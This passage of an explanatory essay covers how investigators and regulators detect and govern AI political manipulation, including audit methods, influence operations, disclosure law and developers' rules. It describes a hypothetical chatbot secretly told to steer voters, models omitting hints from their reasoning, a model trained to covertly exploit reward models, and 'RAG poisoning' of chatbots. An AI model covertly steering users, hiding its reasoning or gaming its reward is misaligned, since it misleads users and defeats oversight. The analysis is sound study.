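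Fourteen trained annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations, two to each conversation. Some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120, while the judge's mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for each annotator's scoring habits, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence of consistency. The relationship is certainly not a coincidence, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

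One of their results shows how a judge could go wrong. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence fell, but its score for pretending to be neutral while secretly steering the user rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model may just have been wording things more cautiously, in which case the judge scored real neutrality as secret steering.

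These findings, together with the moderate agreement among the students in *SELF-PERCEPT*, suggest that readers can identify blatant cases and roughly rank models. Judgments of a single borderline reply depend heavily on who is reading it.

### Asking the same question many times

An investigator can look for a slant by rerunning the model, as with the City Ballot Guide. Suppose an assistant called TownTalk answers questions before a city election. The Orange Party wants to spend $40 million helping tenants with their rent, and the Blue Party wants to spend the same amount repairing old flats. The investigator asks about each plan 100 times, using the same wording and starting a new conversation each time. TownTalk mentions a drawback in 84 answers about Orange's plan and 47 about Blue's.

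This could be fair, because Orange's plan may simply have more drawbacks. So she makes up a plan and asks about it another 200 times, changing only the name of the party behind it. TownTalk mentions a drawback in 78 of the 100 answers about the plan when it is Orange's and 52 of the 100 when it is Blue's. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would occur about once in several thousand such tests. The true gap is probably between 13 and 39 percentage points.

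Smaller differences take more answers to detect. If the true rates were 60% and 52%, she would need about 600 answers for each party to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

She has shown that TownTalk is slanted, but Camargo's argument about reruns implies that she hasn't shown whether the slant came from its operator or its training. The model may have learned from years of news reports that Orange's projects tend to go over budget, which a well-informed voter might consider a good reason for extra caution.

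Her counts also don't show that TownTalk is manipulating anyone. The trickery account also requires that someone meant to lead voters astray. On Tarsney's account, the slant might even help voters. If they began with too high an opinion of Orange's real plan, hearing about more drawbacks could bring them closer to the choice they would endorse after studying it.

Equal treatment would not rule out manipulation by TownTalk either. It might exaggerate both parties' failings to keep users anxious and talking. If it mentioned drawbacks in 95 out of 100 answers about each party, her comparison would show no difference.

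Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), researchers at a NATO-affiliated centre in Riga, made a similar comparison during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Their paper, *LLM grooming, measured*, covers 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Latvia's Russian-speaking voters were therefore getting very different sources. But the rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants find sources. If they are right, the assistants' developers need not have wanted this large slant, although the people running some of those sources may have welcomed it.

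### Looking inside the model

To find out why a model gave an answer, an investigator can ask it, read any reasoning it wrote before answering, or study its internal computation.

The model's explanation of its behavior is weak evidence of what caused it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned from human writing how to explain addition, but had learned to add in a different way. If TownTalk explained why it had mentioned only drawbacks, its explanation might likewise be unrelated to the real cause.

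Reasoning written before the answer is more useful because it can affect the answer, but it is often incomplete. Yanda Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better.

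Incriminating reasoning is therefore more informative than innocent reasoning. If TownTalk wrote privately that a user was afraid of crime and that it would bring up burglaries to win her over, we would have good evidence of how it chose its argument. If it wrote nothing of the kind, it might still have chosen the argument for that reason. The judge in *CogManip* could read private notes like these because the researchers told each model to write down its strategy before every reply. Outside investigators usually can't see such notes, and asking a model for a strategy may make it more strategic.

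Interpretability researchers look within a model's computation for patterns of activity that go with a particular idea, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes. Suppose they found a pattern in TownTalk that seemed to represent the user coming to agree with it, and that suppressing this pattern made TownTalk mention benefits again. This would suggest that TownTalk had been choosing facts for their power to persuade, which matters on the indifference account. But the researchers would have to be right about what the pattern represents. A pattern that usually appears when users are about to agree might represent something else, such as a friendly tone.

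A test at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated systems that score answers during training, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The successful teams could search the training data as well as use interpretability methods, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. The result is more encouraging for a regulator with full access than for a journalist who can only use the public website.

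Even complete knowledge of TownTalk's computation would not reveal its operator's purpose. An investigator might learn that an instruction to dwell on Orange's drawbacks changed the answers, but not whether the operator wanted to mislead voters or believed that they were underestimating those drawbacks. The investigator would need evidence about the operator to learn that, such as emails or a former employee's testimony.

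### Tracing the people behind a campaign

An AI company sometimes has this kind of evidence in its own records. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian campaign was behind a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators apparently controlled the platform through an invented person named Mia Clark, and much of their activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation.

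The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to write campaign material. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, explains that these reports helped reveal campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI could read the reports because the operators had typed them into ChatGPT. Someone who had only the center's publications would have had much less evidence. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of this published material appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently worked in good faith and did not know the operation was Russian.

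An operator's report to a superior is good evidence of what a campaign was trying to do, but weaker evidence that it worked, because operators have an incentive to exaggerate their success. The operators said they had got false stories into the news. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point severity scale. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that OpenAI had not previously reported a campaign it considered high-impact.

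These cases also show that detecting AI authorship is different from detecting manipulation. A perfect detector of AI-written text would not have flagged research that the center's employees wrote themselves. In an earlier Russian case, the accounts used ChatGPT mainly to promote a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI reviewed were copied from elsewhere online. The same detector would flag an honest letter to a newspaper from someone who had used a chatbot to improve her English.

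Such campaigns are deceptive because they hide who is behind them and what those people want. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation this way, and the definition does not mention AI. The Iranian campaign, for instance, used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

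OpenAI can see only what people do with its own services. An operator who ran a freely available model on a private computer would leave no record with any AI company. Outsiders also have to rely largely on OpenAI's account of conversations they cannot read.

### Campaigns that work through other people's chatbots

A campaign can also influence people through a chatbot it doesn't control. Many assistants search the web before answering, so a campaign can publish pages for them to find. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, calls this "RAG poisoning". RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering with the help of a search. The report's case study is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions.

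*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) summarises the results from 3,000 answers that researchers collected from five leading models. In 16.6% of the answers, the model did what the operation's organisers wanted, and in another 30.9% it engaged with the operation's claims without warning that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate. The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links to a network of sites that made one source look like many.

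Outsiders can investigate this kind of manipulation without access to the model by following the links and trying to find out who runs the sites. Showing what those people intended is harder. The researchers found that 98% of the pages they audited let AI companies' programs copy all their text, but a site that isn't trying to manipulate anyone might allow this too. Leaked plans are better evidence of intent. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes documents setting out a Russian goal of shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

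A chatbot can spread a falsehood that its developer did not want to spread. In October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. On the trickery account, whoever made the video to mislead voters was trying to manipulate everyone who believed it, including people who heard the story only from a chatbot. An investigator would presumably find no plan to smear Talarico in the chatbots' instructions.

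Estimates of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda vary widely. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. But *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) finds that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, especially when the questions are about Ukraine in general. When the chatbots do give the Kremlin's view, they question it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly by using too few models and questions.

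These results may be compatible. A chatbot could be fairly reliable on the war as a whole and still repeat a false story about a village that only pro-Kremlin sites have covered. We can therefore learn little from a percentage of bad answers unless we know how the investigators chose their questions.

### How many alarms would be false

The share of an automatic detector's flags that are correct depends on how common manipulation is in the material it checks. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 political messages, of which 1% are manipulative, using a detector that catches 90% of the manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The detector would flag 90 manipulative messages and 495 others, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

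| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If 10% of the messages were manipulative, about two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

This problem would also affect the DeepMind judge. On the clear examples, it found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its alarms were right. With its overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 39% of the examples contained a cue and that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the rest. If only 1% of messages contained a cue and its error rates stayed the same, about 17% of its alarms would be right. The judge may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary text, since it flagged only 1.9% of replies in the simulated conversations where the model was simply helping. But even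 at that rate, only about a third of its alarms would be right.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the regulator sends the 585 flagged messages to another detector with the same error rates. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would flag about 81 of the manipulative messages and 25 of the innocent ones, so about three-quarters of the messages still flagged would be manipulative. In practice, the two detectors will often misclassify the same borderline messages. Human reviewers might do better, especially if they can find out who sent a message and whether its claims are true, but they disagree with each other about hard cases.

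Detectors are more useful for comparing groups of messages than for judging single ones. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of one party's 10,000 messages and about 500 of each rival's. False alarms alone would not explain the difference, unless the detector tends to mistake that party's usual style for manipulation. A regulator could test for this by running the detector on messages from the party that had already been judged fair by careful reviewers. If it rarely flagged those messages, the regulator would have good reason to ask for the party's prompts and records, but could not yet say which of the 2,000 messages were manipulative.

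## Disclosure, law and developers' rules

A regulator that cannot tell which messages are manipulative could instead require everyone who uses AI to influence voters to disclose how they do it. Disclosure might stop an influence from being manipulative, or it might only make the manipulation easier to find.

Suppose the City Ballot Guide told Priya at the start that opponents of Measure 12 ran it and had instructed it to lower support for the measure. If she took this in, the chatbot would no longer be hiding the fact she most needed to allow for, so on the hidden-influence account it would probably stop manipulating her. On the trickery account it could still be manipulating her, because it could distract her from the bus routes even if its bias were obvious. On the indifference view the notice would change nothing, because the opponents would still have chosen the objections for their effect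 on her vote. Telling someone in advance that they will be nagged also doesn't make the nagging easier to bear.

Tarsney likewise thinks that people can know they are being manipulated, as they often do with advertisements and political messages. If that is right, disclosure mainly provides evidence.

### Disclosing the model, the prompt and the output

Some laws, such as California's SB 1001, require bots to identify themselves as bots. Tarsney proposes three stronger requirements for AI-generated content, which could be laws or voluntary norms:

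- **Which bot?** The content identifies the exact version of the model that produced it.
- **What prompt?** It carries a record of the prompt.
- **Original output.** It carries everything the model wrote, before anyone edited it.

A reader could get all this by scanning a code attached to the message. Knowing the model version would let people record which models tend to mislead. The prompt would show whether someone had asked for misleading content, and the original output would stop a campaign from quoting a fair answer selectively.

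In Priya's case, the prompt alone would expose the plan. But a slightly more careful group could meet all three requirements and still mislead her. It could ask a model for "a short guide to Measure 12", generate a hundred drafts, and publish one that happened to leave out the bus routes. The model, the prompt and the unedited output would not reveal the plan. Hackenburg and colleagues have already used a reward model to choose between drafts in a similar way. To catch this, the rules would have to cover the discarded drafts and how the group chose between them.

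The proposal would also leave training opaque, because the name of a model version doesn't reveal which answers its developer rewarded. Tarsney suggests that regulators could require tests of every version before release and publish the results, as they do with car safety. Such tests would suit his own account, which judges statements by their effects. They would help much less on the indifference view, because a test can show that a model misleads people without showing why it produced the words it did.

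Enforcement is also difficult. Developers can hide a statistical pattern called a watermark in AI-written text, but Tarsney doubts that a watermark in a few sentences could encode a whole prompt. He would rather have AI companies keep records of what their models write, check suspicious content against those records, and cut off customers who repeatedly break the rules. This could work if a few companies controlled all the powerful models, but it does little about a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

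Tarsney would also have separate AI systems add context to misleading statements. Priya could learn about the three bus routes from a note under the five objections, but not from any information about the prompt. But whoever trained the system that writes these notes would have some of the same power over voters as the City Ballot Guide's operator. Tarsney recognises this, and would make such notes compulsory only with very strong assurances that the training was politically neutral. One way to pursue neutrality would be to collect the human feedback used in training from a random sample of the population.

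### Labelling political messages as AI-made

A label saying that AI wrote the message is a much simpler form of disclosure, and the most common. Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

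The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

Readers who were weighing the argument had little reason to change their response, because a good argument for paying student athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it. The result therefore doesn't mean that they were careless. An authorship label gives no information about who paid for a message, what it omits or whether its claims are true. This fits the earlier experiments, in which "Sponsored" labels on books did much less than warnings that revealed a chatbot's tactics and hidden aim.

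### When transparency itself manipulates

Some philosophers think disclosure can be used to manipulate people. In *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), Wang argues that explaining how an algorithm works can set up norms, make them look scientific, and lead people to follow them less critically.

Wang's main example is the FICO score. More than 90% of American lenders use it to judge whether someone is likely to repay a loan, according to *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (Klenk, 2023). The public can find out what kinds of data go into the score, so people learn, for instance, that paying bills on time counts in their favour. According to Wang, they gradually come to see the behaviour it rewards as natural and necessary and the score itself as objective, and they stop asking whether it is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders benefit because they can charge interest to disciplined borrowers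 who are less likely to default. Wang concludes that the disclosure manipulates people by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

Klenk agrees that transparency can be manipulative but rejects this explanation. People follow norms all the time, and it is unclear why that should count as a vulnerability when other universal traits, such as sociability, do not. And if the scoring system is unfair, the system itself harms people, and keeping its rules secret would hardly be better.

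Wang could reply that publishing the rules helps an unfair system to survive. Klenk answers that this would only deprive people of a possible improvement, not make them worse off, and that nobody has shown that secrecy would lead to reform. The request for evidence is reasonable, but the distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them seems too convenient. If a lender publishes a reassuring explanation to defeat a reform that was about to pass, borrowers suffer a real loss, even though their position stays the same.

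Klenk's own explanation relies on the indifference view, under which the answer depends on why the organisation chose its method of being transparent. A company that explains its algorithm by video because videos may help people learn isn't manipulating anyone, but it is if it makes the same video because it expects to win favour with users. Likewise, FICO's explanations are manipulative if FICO gives them to make people think well of the score, but not if it is sincerely trying to answer people's questions about credit.

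Klenk includes complying with regulation among the motives that could make transparency manipulative. This is a useful warning for anyone designing disclosure rules, since a legal duty gives companies a reason to publish that has nothing to do with helping users understand. But it goes a bit far. A notice that a company writes only to satisfy a regulator may be useless, but it may not be an attempt to influence users, in which case it would fail Klenk's first condition for manipulation. Klenk cites research by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues which found that telling people an advertisement is personalised does not significantly change their decisions. He thinks that revealing reasons to users will often take more than making information available.

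Ulrik Franke first replied to Wang that we can accept the facts about credit scoring without concluding that anything is wrong. Franke borrowed a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whether you would still want to do something if you knew what had caused you to want it. A cardholder might learn that she pays on time partly because lenders designed the score to reward it, and still be glad to do so. Another might realise that the score had encouraged her to borrow when she could have paid cash, and stop borrowing.

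Wang answers that this is a political question, not just a matter of individual attitudes. He argues that people don't have to examine every habit, but a democracy needs them to be able to when they want to, especially where algorithms may be shaping their political views. He adds that an unjust system remains unjust even when the people in it are content, and draws a comparison with the "happy slaves" in some accounts of nineteenth-century America. That comparison is far too strong for a credit score. His point about democracy is better, but it supports protecting people's ability to question a system more than it supports calling an accurate explanation manipulative.

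In *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), Franke connects the dispute to Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty (freedom from outside constraints) and positive liberty (roughly, living as your higher or truer self would choose). Berlin warned that people in power can claim to know what others' higher selves want. Franke worries that attempts to stop manipulative transparency carry the same risk, because they try to improve how people decide.

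Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replies that the indifference view requires only that people who influence others try to reveal reasons to them, and doesn't prescribe what anyone should believe or want. The view also leaves open whether a particular act of manipulation is permissible, so anyone who wants to ban one needs a further argument. This is a good defence of the definition, but it is less reassuring about enforcement, because officials applying the view to political messages would have to decide which ways of presenting a tax or a war reveal reasons to voters, and could easily abuse that power.

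### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal definition of AI manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban.

If Priya's city were in the EU, a regulator seeking to penalise the City Ballot Guide's operator would have to prove every element in this table and a plausible causal link between them.

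| Element | What the regulator would have to show | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The chatbot used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Conversations, the system prompt and repeated tests |
| Purpose or effect | The techniques had the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | The operator's records, or an experiment on users |
| Impaired decision | They appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and people decided differently as a result | A comparison with similar people who did not use the chatbot |
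| Significant harm | The changed decisions caused significant harm, or were reasonably likely to | Evidence about the consequences of the vote |

The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice. They also include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people overlook something else. Misdirection could describe the five objections. The ban also covers attempts at influence that people are aware of but whose effect they cannot control or resist, so the definition leaves some room for pressure as well as trickery.

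For the ban to apply, a manipulative technique must be "purposefully" manipulative, but no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission cites Carroll and colleagues on how a system can learn manipulation in training. If the behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, the system falls outside the ban. This approach roughly combines Klenk's idea that a function can replace an intention with the view that manipulation depends on the designer's negligence.

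A regulator's job is much easier when the law accepts proof of an effect. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. Graff prefers to judge online influence by the risks it poses to people's autonomy.

**The impaired decision.** According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the influence must be substantial and go beyond lawful persuasion. An emotional appeal is generally acceptable if it is open and the information is accurate. The Commission draws on EU consumer law, where the test is whether a practice is likely to influence an average consumer. That test is less helpful when a chatbot adapts its message to each person.

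A regulator could compare 1,000 people who use the City Ballot Guide with 1,000 who use the same chatbot without the secret instruction. If 56% of the first group and 48% of the second then planned to vote no, the difference would probably not be due to chance. It would suggest that the instruction had raised the number planning to vote no by about 80 per 1,000 users. It would not show whether the instruction had changed Priya's plan, but the ban also covers effects on groups. The regulator would still have to rely on people's stated plans, because the ballot is secret.

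The AI Act's test resembles Tarsney's, but it depends on whether people would have made the same decision without the technique, while Tarsney's depends on which decision they would endorse after studying the evidence. If a chatbot manipulates someone into a choice that she would endorse on reflection, she has still made a decision she would not otherwise have made.

The **significant harm** requirement is probably the biggest obstacle in political cases. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, and that officials should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is. A changed vote is not obviously any of these kinds of harm. The Forum says that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing significant harm. If Measure 12 failed, people who depended on the three bus routes might suffer,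 but the regulator would have to connect their losses to the chatbot and not just to an unpopular tax. A successful campaign to manipulate an election could therefore fall outside this ban.

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft of the law for protecting behaviour but not preferences. A system might change what people want now and affect what they do only much later. The enacted text still refers to distorted behaviour and decisions. A chatbot that gradually made Priya hostile to all public spending might not change any identifiable decision for years, and by then the cause would be very hard to trace.

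Those who supply AI systems (providers) or use them professionally (deployers) can be fined up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The rules for deployers exempt people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who uses a chatbot to mislead a few neighbours about a vote may not be covered.

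National authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. But people who don't notice they are being steered won't complain, so an authority would do better to run its own tests and then demand the operator's prompt and records than to wait for complaints.

### Transparency duties and political advertising

The AI Act's transparency duties are much broader than its ban, and they do not require proof of harm. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that they took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. Deployers must disclose deep fakes (realistic but artificial images, audio or video) and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The law firm COBALT explains that generative systems already on the market had extra time to meet the requirement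 to mark synthetic content, but this ended on 2 December 2026.

These duties would do little about the City Ballot Guide. Priya already knows that it is a chatbot, and she wouldn't learn its operator's aim from the notice. A campaign can also avoid labelling AI-assisted text if a person reviews it before publication, according to Usercentrics, a company that sells privacy software. This exemption makes sense for a newspaper whose editor checks an article and takes responsibility for it, but it also covers a misleading leaflet that a campaign manager has reviewed and approved.

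The AI Act duties that would give investigators the most useful records do not apply yet. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and requires such systems to have technical documentation and keep logs. Legislators have postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027. Until then, a regulator may find that the operator of a political chatbot has kept very few records.

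The EU's separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, deals more directly with who is behind a message. Political advertisements must carry a label identifying the sponsor and the election, referendum or law concerned, with a link to details such as the amount spent. Online advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data to target political messages. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion or political opinions, and must disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver an advertisement.

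This would tell Priya what she most needs to know if the City Ballot Guide counts as political advertising. There is a good case that the Guide counts, because the regulation covers messages designed to influence a vote, though the rules fit posters and paid posts better than a chatbot that answers questions. Even then, the operator wouldn't have to publish its system prompt, so Priya would know that opponents of the tax were paying for the chatbot, but not that they had told it to conceal their aim.

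### Rights against manipulation

Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by governments or companies. He is more cautious about a general legal right, because "manipulation" is vague and a broad ban could cover much ordinary conduct. He would start by prohibiting particular practices, especially those that trick people out of money or time without their real consent. One candidate would be a subscription that renews automatically and is very hard to cancel.

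This approach makes sense for commerce, where a court can often identify what someone lost and return it. It is harder to apply to politics, because Priya hasn't lost any money and a court can't return her vote. Legislators could still prohibit specific acts, such as running a campaign chatbot that claims to be neutral. Such acts would be much easier to prove than manipulation in general, and banning them would threaten free speech less.

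In *Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI*, Rinaldi (2026) starts from freedom of thought, which Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. In principle this protection is absolute, so no public interest can justify interfering with freedom of thought, but in practice it has mostly covered settled religious and philosophical beliefs. Rinaldi argues that it should also cover the processes by which people form beliefs and political judgments, because chatbots now take part in those processes through long, personalised conversations. Article 10, which protects freedom of opinion, would add protection for the stage between private thought and public expression.

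The proposal has an advantage over the AI Act's ban, because interfering with someone's thinking could be wrong even if it caused no measurable harm. It would also limit governments, whose attempts to regulate political chatbots could interfere with how people form opinions. Franke's worry about officials who claim to know how others should think is some reason to want that limit.

But an absolute right, which no public interest can outweigh, needs a narrow definition of interference. Every canvasser and newspaper columnist tries to affect how people form political judgments, and the right can't prohibit all such attempts. Courts would have to decide which influences damage the process, and would face the same disputes philosophers have about bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

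### Developers' own rules

Developers also write rules for their models, and these can cover conduct that no law prohibits. Anthropic uses the constitution it published in January 2026 to train its general-access Claude models. In it, the company tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

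These rules draw on several philosophical accounts. The ban on bypassing rational agency resembles accounts that define manipulation by its effect on reasoning, though Anthropic's other rules also cover influence that doesn't literally bypass it. The requirement of accuracy and relevance is very close to Noggle's norms for belief and emotion. The remark about disclosure is similar to the hidden-influence account, but Anthropic treats concealment as a warning sign rather than the definition of manipulation, so open pressure can still break the rules. Businesses that build products on Claude also may not turn it against their own users, for example by having it create false urgency.

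Anthropic's honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, not to a persuasive essay that a user has asked it to write. That is reasonable, because the user knows the essay is one-sided. But a campaign worker could request such an essay and send it to 50,000 voters as neutral advice. The essay would then mislead the voters, even though Claude had been honest with the campaign worker. Preventing this depends on other rules about how customers may use the model, and on whether Anthropic can find out what they do with the model's output.

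OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Manipulation would most obviously conflict with honesty and human agency. The emphasis on agency resembles the view that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, which answers the evaluation question more than it defines manipulation.

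A 2025 version of the Model Spec was more specific. It prohibited the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. Like the trickery account, this rule covers misleading someone with true statements. But the City Ballot Guide's agenda is its operator's, so a rule about the model's own agenda would not be enough to prevent what happened to Priya.

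An outsider can test some of these rules by experiment. She could write a system prompt telling a model to invent a registration deadline, run it 200 times, and count how often the model obeys. Even a few clear cases would show that the model sometimes breaks a rule against false urgency. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, models secretly promoted books to readers. That case is less clear, since many of the readers may have liked the books.

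Other rules are much harder to check. To find out whether Claude would have been "comfortable" disclosing an influence, an outsider would need to know what comfort means for a language model and how to measure it. She could ask Claude, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. If Claude refused an instruction to invent a deadline in all 200 runs, she would have good evidence about that instruction, but Claude might still follow a differently worded one.
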